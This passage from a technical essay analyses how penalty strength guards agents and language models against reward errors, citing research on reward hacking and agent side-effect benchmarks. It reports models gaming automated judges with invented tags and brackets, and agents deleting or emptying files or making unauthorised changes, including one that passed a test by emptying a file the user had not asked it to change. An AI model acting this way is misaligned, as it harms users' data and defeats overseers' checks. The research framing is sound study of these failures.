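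Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse this problem for a language model trained against an automated judge. In their simplest case, the judge scores good outputs correctly but overrates bad ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's outputs is bad, and the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones when they should be one point below. The judge's average error on the original model's outputs is only 0.002 points, but after training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, 96% of the model's outputs are bad.

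Checking ordinary outputs is an inefficient way to find such errors. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, all equally rare, and each human label corrects the judge on only one output. After 70,000 labels on the original model's outputs, about half of the bad ones would remain unlabelled, and the trained model would still produce one of these 92% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect labels on outputs from a model already trained against the faulty judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. By their theorem, 1,600 such labels would correct all 100 errors with at least 95% probability. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, this method reduced exploitation of the judge, while labels on the original model's outputs did not.

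### When every step is worth the same

Shrinkage also depends on the curvature h. If each further step is worth as much as the last, h is zero and there is no finite optimum to shrink. With an estimated payoff of θ̂x and a proportional penalty at rate β, each step away from the status quo has a net value of θ̂ − β. The agent goes as far as it can if this is positive and stays put if it is negative. Raising β therefore has no effect on the agent's action unless β reaches θ̂, and above θ̂ the agent doesn't move at all.

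Traders face the same problem when their expected profit is proportional to their position. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) studies a trader who pays a proportional cost and whose only risk control is a cap on the size of the position. Once the forecast of the next price change is strong enough to justify a first trade, the best strategy is always to hold the largest permitted position, long or short, and to switch between the two when the forecast passes a threshold. The trading cost affects how often the trader switches but not the size of the position, which is set by the cap alone.

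An error in the objective can mean that no penalty rate β makes an agent act correctly. Suppose an agent can sort, delete or leave each of 1,000 files, and the penalty subtracts β points for each change. The reward model correctly values sorting a file at 3 points but wrongly values deleting it at 5. If each action counts as one change, the agent deletes every file when β is below 5 and leaves them all alone when β is above 5. No β makes it sort them, because the penalty lowers both scores equally and deleting a file still scores 2 points more than sorting it. If deletion counted as three changes, any β between 1 and 3 would make the agent sort every file.

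Designers often start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the next reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

A quadratic penalty avoids the jump because the agent moves θ̂/β from the status quo, or less if it reaches a limit first. But a linear payoff has no optimum to overshoot. Halving every move halves the average payoff, which helps only if the agent does harm on average. A cap on the number of files the agent may touch would at least limit the damage, whatever the error in θ̂.

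### Changes that nobody can undo

Averaging many noisy estimates works for an investor because one who buys too much this month can sell next month, but an agent that deletes files can only increase the number deleted. Suppose the right number to delete never changes, and each new estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that could restore files would move to each new estimate and have an expected loss of 2 at every step. An agent that can't restore them ends up at the highest estimate so far. Starting from well below the right number, it would be 3.1 too high on average after ten estimates, with an expected loss of 5.4, and 5.0 too high after a hundred. A penalty measured from the agent's latest position slows its approach to these high estimates, but later low estimates still can't reduce the number deleted.

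Taking an irreversible action now also gives up the value of waiting to learn more. Suppose deleting a folder gains 3 points if nobody needs it, which is 80% likely, and loses 10 if somebody does. Deleting it now is worth 0.4 on average. If the owner can say tomorrow whether anyone needs it, and the delay is harmless, waiting is worth 2.4. An agent that considers only deleting the folder now or keeping it for good would delete it. A penalty on deletion of between 0.4 and 3 would make this agent wait today but still let it delete the folder tomorrow if nobody needs it. If the agent will never find out whether anyone needs the folder, deleting it now is better on average, and the same penalty would prevent that. The right penalty therefore depends on what the agent can still learn, which a formula based on v and d doesn't include.

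Measures of reachability penalise irreversible changes more than reversible ones, although relative reachability levels off after the first few losses. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could also prompt the agent to ask its designers for feedback. This suits irreversible actions because asking first can prevent a loss that could not be repaired later. It would help only if the measure detects the change, and coding agents have already damaged files not mentioned in their tasks.

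### Penalties on beneficial change

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements that nobody thought to request. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. People would welcome this, but the penalty gives the agent a reason not to do it.

The penalty can favour the more harmful of two options. Suppose the same plant can use either of two reactions, each of which makes product worth 10 points. One releases a tonne of poison and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen. If the designers penalise waste by β points per tonne, the reactions score 10 − β and 10 − 3β. The agent chooses the reaction that releases poison for any β between 0 and 10, and closes the plant if β is higher.

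Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment almost any action, even a harmless one like walking across a room, eventually changes details such as the weather. An agent that predicts these changes accurately incurs a large penalty for every action. If the designers lower β so that the agent can act, they also weaken the penalty on real damage. Comparing probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, might help, because chance disturbances would blur the trivial differences.

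A better measure would penalize harmful changes, ignore neutral ones and reward good ones. Attainable utility preservation could do some of this through its auxiliary goals, but designers would then have to say which changes they value, and that is the part of the objective they found hard to write. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed that the agent choose informative questions to ask about which features it may change. People can answer these without assigning numbers, as long as they understand the features.

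### Rare errors of enormous size

Kwa and colleagues found that a KL penalty can fail even when the reference policy is entirely trustworthy, if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. They proved that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

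To see how, suppose the reward model wrongly gives a score of t to one output in every t³. A policy can copy the reference policy almost all the time and produce such an output with probability 10/t, which raises its average score by 10. The table also gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of Σ π(a)²/π0(a):

| Score t | Frequency under the reference policy | New frequency | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
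|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 16.1 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 20.7 |

The rarer the error, the smaller the KL penalty for exploiting it. In the last row, the policy has gained 10 points of measured reward but practically no true quality, since all but one output in a million are as good as before. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

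Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true quality above any given level. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

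Light-tailed errors can still cause problems, because they may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments as training against a learned reward continued. They also note that future reward models may have heavier tails than the ones they tested.

Designers can prevent enormous errors by capping the reward, but a cap is harmful when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

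Another remedy is to change the penalty. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises as the error gets rarer, because it squares the new probability and divides by the old one, which gives great weight to outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the increase in measured reward finite. In the paper's experiments, the measured reward was also closer to a more reliable reward under Rényi penalties than under KL penalties. But the theorem covers only the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee that true quality improves.

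### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL penalty toward a trusted person's behaviour would rule out anything that person would never do. Designers rarely know the exact probabilities of the person's actions, so they train a model to imitate the person and penalise divergence from the model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for capable agents.

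Training an imitator ensures that it gives reasonable probabilities to what the person does, but not that it gives zero probability to what the person would never do. Suppose the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

Cohen and colleagues expect this gap to matter most in new situations, where the imitator has no record of what the person would do. A careful predictor then has to give some probability to many possible behaviours, especially simple patterns. An agent can switch to one of these patterns and incur a single KL penalty for the switch. The imitator bases its predictions on recent behaviour, so it then gives the pattern a high probability, and continuing the pattern adds almost no further penalty. If the switch adds 6.9 and the agent then acts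 for 1,000 steps, the average divergence per step is below 0.01, which would look harmless.

They proved a version of this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable pattern and favours those with short descriptions. Once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy obtains nearly the highest possible reward while incurring only a limited total KL penalty, however long the policy runs. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly. This is worrying if the reward is wrong in a way that makes obtaining nearly maximal reward dangerous.

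Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the imitator and the simulated student in a conversation. The agent played the teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 10 or 20 per conversation, it learned to give mostly empty replies, which drew neutral responses and a moderate reward. It used much of its budget in the first few turns. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher 85% of the time over the agent with a budget of 10, and 89% of the time over the agent with a budget of 20. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent gave empty replies at least as often.

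This confirms that an agent can move an imitator into a simple pattern and stay there while incurring little penalty. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the silent policy isn't simple for the reason the proof requires, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they used were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the person that remains plausible. Suppose three plausible models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero. Their average is about 0.4%, which an agent could exploit, but the pessimistic imitator gives the action zero. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, the agent's KL divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and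 the agent asks for help with probability equal to the remainder. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a set of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic, since every model in the set might miss the same possibility.

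## How strong the penalty should be and what experiments show

The best coefficient, hv/d², depends on how noisy the estimated optimum is and how far the true optimum lies from the status quo. Nobody observes either quantity directly, but investors can test several coefficients on past returns that they left out of the estimation, as Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel did. They can then see which coefficient works by calculating what the portfolio would have earned with each one.

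An agent's designers usually have no record of true payoffs, only more judgements of the kind used to build the reward model. If they score each penalty coefficient β with the reward model itself, β = 0 comes out best, because a penalty lowers the best score an agent can get from that model. Fresh judgements from the same people contain new sampling noise, so designers can use them to measure how far the old noise misled the agent. But the fresh judgements also contain any bias that those people share.

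Suppose h = 1, v = 4 and the true optimum is 2 units above the status quo, but people overvalue change, so the estimates are 2 units too high on average. The designers' choice then depends on what they use as a test:

| Test used to choose β | Chosen β | Shrinkage weight s | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward model | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Fresh judgements from the same people | 0.25 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
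| True payoffs | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Fresh judgements halve the loss, but the designers still choose a β only a sixth as large as the best one, because they treat the biased optimum as if it were the true one.

### Substitutes for held-out returns

Designers could run the same tasks at several values of β and have people compare what the agent did. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. They warn that frequent requests for approval tire users, who then often approve everything blindly. They propose holding an agent's changes in a staging area until the user has reviewed them. This would also let designers try a weak penalty without risking the original files.

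But reviewers don't always know the right answer. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether users had authorised 106 possible actions by office agents and reached no clear majority on 28.

An ensemble of reward models can help estimate v. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the usual method, which measures uncertainty by the variance of several models' scores for the same answer and requires extra memory and computation. Designers who also have many similar decisions can then estimate d² by subtracting v from the average squared gap between the estimated optimum and the status quo.

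In the archive example, that average gap is 6.25 (in hundreds of files, squared). If the ensemble correctly estimates v as 2.25, then d² is 4 and the best β is 1.13. But models trained on the same comparisons share many of their errors, so their disagreement can understate v. If it gives an estimate of only 0.5, the designers would set β at 0.17, and the penalty would remove 8% of the movement instead of 36%.

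Laidlaw and colleagues derive a coefficient from a different quantity. Let r now stand for the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true reward over the reference policy's ordinary behaviour, and let σ be the standard deviation of those scores. They prove that an agent does better than the reference policy under the true objective whenever this expression is positive:

gain in measured reward − β√χ², with β = σ√(1 − r²)

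For a single decision, χ² is Σ π(a)²/π0(a) − 1, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent favours actions that are rare under π0. The coefficient β is 0.8σ when r = 0.6 and 0.31σ when r = 0.95. If the scores equal the true reward plus independent noise, 1 − r² is the share of their variance that comes from noise, so β rises with noise, as a shrinkage weight does. The formula for β doesn't include the distance d because it is based on the worst error consistent with r, not on minimising an average loss.

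Suppose the scores have σ = 1 and are accurate, except that they overrate deleting a directory by 10 points. The reference policy deletes a directory in 1 in 10,000 outputs, so this error lowers r only to 0.995, which gives β = 0.1. For an agent that always deletes a directory, √χ² is about 100, so the penalty is 10 points, just enough to cancel the error. But designers have to estimate r from a sample. If reviewers grade 1,000 ordinary outputs, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes a deletion. The designers would then estimate r as 1 and set β to zero.

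The remaining substitute is a test environment where the designers know the true objective because they wrote it. Lindner and colleagues compare this to running a trading system on historical data, and suggest a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. A β chosen this way will suit the real environment only if h, v and d are similar there. The right β also depends on units, since it converts an amount of change into points of reward, so designers who double every reward have to double β to get the same behaviour.

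Lindner and colleagues also point out that a penalty corresponds to a limit on change, and that some designers may find the limit easier to choose. In the archive example, h is 2 and the agent moves θ̂/(2 + β) hundred files. A limit of 200 files has the same effect as β = 1.5 when θ̂ is 7, as β = 0.5 when θ̂ is 5, and as no penalty when θ̂ is 4 or less. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust the coefficient while the agent works, raising it after observed harms and lowering it after safe actions.

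### Early experiments on penalty strength

Turner and colleagues varied β, the penalty coefficient in attainable utility preservation, in small grid worlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal. If it caused a side effect, such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, the experimenters deducted 2 points, but the agent couldn't see this deduction. In the crate world, the agent caused side effects when β was small. When β was above 1, it never reached the goal in any world that had one.

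That upper limit follows from how the penalty is scaled. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer earn anything for its auxiliary goals and incurs a scaled penalty of exactly 1. Finishing is therefore worth 1 − β. If the goal had been worth 2 points, the limit would have been 2. Turner and colleagues suggest that β loosely expresses how wrong the designers think the reward is, but here its useful range depended on the size of the reward. The reward also left out part of the objective but contained no noise, so the experiment tests whether the penalty can replace the missing part.

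Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each one. As the language model moved further from its starting policy, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

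Let q be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the change in true reward:

- choosing the highest-scoring of n answers: q(a − cq)
- reinforcement learning: q(a − c log q)

The constants a and c depend on the reward model. With the first method, the true reward peaks at q = a/(2c) and returns to its starting value at twice that q, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the true reward returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held in a later test with 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences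 without a separate reward model.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to higher true reward. For reinforcement learning, the value of *a* barely changed with the reward model's size, so *c* must have fallen as the models grew. A lower *c* puts the peak further from the starting policy, which agrees with the prediction that a more accurate objective needs a weaker pull. But the labels always favored the answer that the large model supplying them scored higher, so none of the error came from noisy labels.

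Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. In the one-dimensional example, a penalty also works only by changing how far the agent moves. With several assets, though, a quadratic penalty also reduced the fragile bets more than the sound ones. Gao and colleagues saw no comparable benefit from the KL penalty.

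Gao and colleagues conclude from the downturn in the curves that the scores contained errors other than independent normal noise. If an answer's score were its true reward plus only that noise, the best estimate of its true reward would be the score shrunk toward the average, with the average given a weight equal to the noise's share of the variance. If half of the variance were noise, answers that scored 4 points above average would have a true reward 2 points above average, on average, and those that scored 8 points above would have one 4 points above. The ranking would stay the same, so true reward should never fall as the score rises.

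Ordinary noise matters less when an agent only ranks answers than when it chooses an amount, because shrinking every score by the same fraction leaves the best answer unchanged. An agent deciding how many files to move, however, will move fewer if its estimate shrinks. The falling curves show that staying near a reference policy can help when a reward is wrong, but they aren't evidence that the penalty corrects for equal, independent noise.

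### Penalties tested against a known objective

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments where they could measure the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs in four of them (higher is better). "KL on actions" is the usual penalty, and "χ² on occupancy" is the alternative, which compares how often each policy takes each action in each state. For the chatbot, the two penalties differ only in the formula used (KL or χ²).

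| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the policy it started from. The KL penalty prevented most of that harm, but agents trained with it barely improved on the reference policy for pandemics and did slightly worse than it for glucose. Penalising the right kind of change let the glucose agent achieve most of the available improvement.

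The errors in these rewards are mainly omissions and wrong weights. In the pandemic simulator, for example, the reward leaves out the political cost of some decisions. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at its best coefficient, which they identified using the true reward. Designers without the true reward would do worse. The χ² and occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of coefficients, which helps designers who have to guess the coefficient.

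In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses no reference policy. They penalise the squared length of the gradient, which measures how sharply the average score responds to small changes in the language model's parameters. They argue that exploiting a faulty reward often means finding a sharp peak in the score, so training should favour flatter peaks.

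They trained small language models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One checked the answer by rule and gave some credit for correct formatting. The other replaced the check with another language model's score, which the trained model learned to raise by adding brackets and invented tags. Accuracy on new problems was:

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
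|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy under the more reliable reward but raised it under the exploitable one, by more than 50 percentage points for the larger model. A penalty that suits an exploitable reward can therefore be too strong for a more reliable one. However, the judge's errors were systematic, whereas a shrinkage weight corrects for random noise.

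The gradient penalty also did better than the KL penalty on general instructions. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method, and a 3B model's answers then beat reference answers 59.2% of the time with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. A penalty can therefore limit the damage from a wrong reward without pulling the agent toward a status quo. They warn that the gradient penalty could fail if a reward model has a broad, flat region of wrong scores.

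They also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy resets to the current policy at regular intervals. If training finds the best policy between resets, each round multiplies the odds of a better answer by the same factor. After i rounds the policy is

π(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(i·r(a)/β)

where r(a) is again the reward. This is the policy that a fixed reference would give with a penalty of β/i, so in theory resetting only weakens the pull. On a task of summarising online posts, however, resetting raised a 1B model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β that they tried did as well. They attribute the gain to the flatter solutions that training reaches between resets. Resets helped two other models as well but made almost no difference to the strongest one, at 82.0% against 82.5%.

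### Varying noise and penalty strength together

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, came closest to the experiment needed to test the shrinkage argument. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. In half the experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained a language model with several strengths of KL penalty.

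They compared a single reward model with three ways of using an ensemble of five: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. These penalty strengths gave the highest final true reward:

| Reward used in training | Best β, no mislabelled pairs | Best β, 25% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average of five | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Lowest of five | 0.01 | 0.01 |
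| Average minus variance | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best penalty rose with noise for the average score, as it should if it corrects for noise, but didn't change for the other three methods. This is less surprising for the two cautious methods, which already allow for uncertainty in the reward, but for the single model it counts against the prediction. With mislabelled pairs, the single model needed β = 0.2 to stop the true reward from falling late in training, but its final result was much worse than with a weaker penalty. The two cautious methods needed only β = 0.01 to prevent the fall.

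The comparison is too coarse to settle the question, because the best values of β differ by a factor of ten or not at all. Training also always stopped after 3,000 steps, which limits movement even without a penalty. Mislabelling changes the size of the scores as well. If 25% of labels are wrong, the better answer is labelled as better 75% of the time, and the standard reward model fits this with a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1, however clear the true preference. With perfect labels, the gap can grow much larger. Unless the experimenters rescale the scores, the same β causes more shrinkage when the labels are noisy, so the best β could stay at 0.01 even if the best amount of shrinkage had risen.

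*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) also tested three levels of reward noise and two baseline rewards in a recommendation task. As noise and baseline reward rose together, a method with a KL penalty began to outperform a competing method, provided its penalty strength was suitable. The comparison used each method's best-performing training schedule but didn't show how the best penalty strength changed with noise.

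A penalty that works best at an intermediate β hasn't necessarily corrected an error in the reward. In *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), an image generator gained 0.19 points without a KL penalty, 0.25 with β = 0.01, 0.14 with β = 0.1 and almost nothing with β = 1. The points came from a reward model, not from a known true objective. The penalty also made training more stable, which could explain the peak even if the reward were perfect.

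### Side effects in current agents

The largest recent tests of office and coding agents measure side effects but don't include a penalty coefficient. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised. A program then replays the agent's changes and checks whether the agent met the goal and whether it made any unauthorised changes.

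Each of eleven language models attempted every task once. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two with that subject. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases. The rate on other tasks was 8.4%. For example, when a user wanted a reply to a client's complaint, four models also commented on a linked support ticket.

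Models that completed similar numbers of tasks differed widely in side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. These percentages don't measure how much harm the changes would do.

An appendix describes an attempt to reduce side effects by changing the instructions given to three models on 115 of the riskier tasks. A "confirmation" instruction required the agent to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. A "preview" instruction required it to list all its intended changes before making any.

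| Model | Instruction | Unauthorised changes | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Original | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| | Confirmation | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| | Preview | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Original | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| | Confirmation | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| | Preview | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Original | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| | Confirmation | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| | Preview | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. The benchmark counts the goal as met on all 45 ambiguous tasks, so the whole loss falls on the other 70. For GPT-5.4, the loss was 19 of those tasks, or 27%. The loss may be smaller in real use, because nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, and many users would have said yes. Preview lowered the share of goals met by less, but its reduction in unauthorised changes was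 statistically significant only for Qwen.

The confirmation instruction works somewhat like a fixed penalty on certain actions, but it targets particular risks. A uniform turnover penalty would discourage a requested reply as much as an unrequested comment. The study tested each instruction at only one strength, so it doesn't show at what point extra caution starts to do more harm than good.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on coding tasks in November 2026. One task asks for a script that appends a second file to a first without adding the same material again when rerun. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. The combined file was correct, so the script would have passed an ordinary test.

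On average, four models completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but they completed only 37.0% without causing the harm that each task tests for, and 58.2% while causing it. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 44.7% of the tasks without causing the harm.

These figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in normal use. Chen and colleagues started from 200 ordinary tasks and had language models reword each one, up to five times, until an agent completed it and caused harm. They kept the 150 examples that automated judges rated highest. The models that helped build the benchmark were not among the four tested. People who checked 25 of the chosen tasks considered 84% valid.

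Penalizing the number of changed files might not prevent the harm in the example. The agent could have left the second file alone and created a marker file to record the merge, but that also counts as one change. Neither benchmark includes a reward estimate with a known error or a reference point at a known distance from the optimum, so neither can show whether a penalty corrects a noisy objective.

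### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would start with a known true objective, such as the large reward model that Gao and colleagues used. Experimenters would train many smaller reward models on it, varying the noise separately from any bias or omission and rescaling the scores so that β is comparable across models. For each reward model, they would train agents with a range of penalties, including none, from starting points at different distances from the true optimum, then find the β that gives the highest true reward on average.

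The explanations for why a penalty helps make different predictions about that best β:

| Change to the experiment | If the penalty corrects noise | If it protects something the reward omits | If it makes training more stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the noise | Falls to zero | Stays above zero | Stays above zero |
| Quadruple the noise variance | Quadruples | Stays about the same | No fixed prediction |
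| Add the omitted feature to the reward | Stays about the same | Falls to zero | Stays about the same |

If the noise explanation is right, tripling the distance between the starting point and the true optimum should also cut the best β to a ninth of its original value. More than one explanation may apply to the same agent, so the experimenters would have to make these changes one at a time. They should also compare each penalised agent with an unpenalised one that stops after moving equally far. If both do equally well, the penalty helps only by limiting movement.

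The number of reward models matters because each one is a single draw of the noise, and retraining an agent on the same reward model doesn't add another draw. For one decision with h = 1, v = 4 and d = 2, halving every move should lower the expected loss from 2 to 1. Experimenters would need about 22 separately trained reward models for that gain to reach two standard errors, even if they compared both agents on the same reward models. A language model that answers many prompts provides more decisions per reward model, but the extra decisions help only to the extent that the reward model's errors differ from prompt to prompt.

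A version for office agents could check changes against a known list, as SABench does. The prediction takes a different form because actions such as sending an email or cancelling a meeting are all or nothing. Suppose the possible actions have normally distributed true values with mean m and variance τ², and the agent's estimates add independent, normally distributed errors with variance V. By Bayes' rule, an action is worth taking if its estimated value exceeds −Vm/τ², so this is the best penalty per action.

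If a typical action does 1 point of harm and both variances are 4, the best penalty is 1 point. Doubling the variance of the errors doubles the penalty to 2. If a typical action instead does 1 point of good, as it might for an agent clearing a backlog of requests, the formula gives −1. The agent should then act even when its estimate is slightly negative, and any penalty on acting makes its decisions worse.
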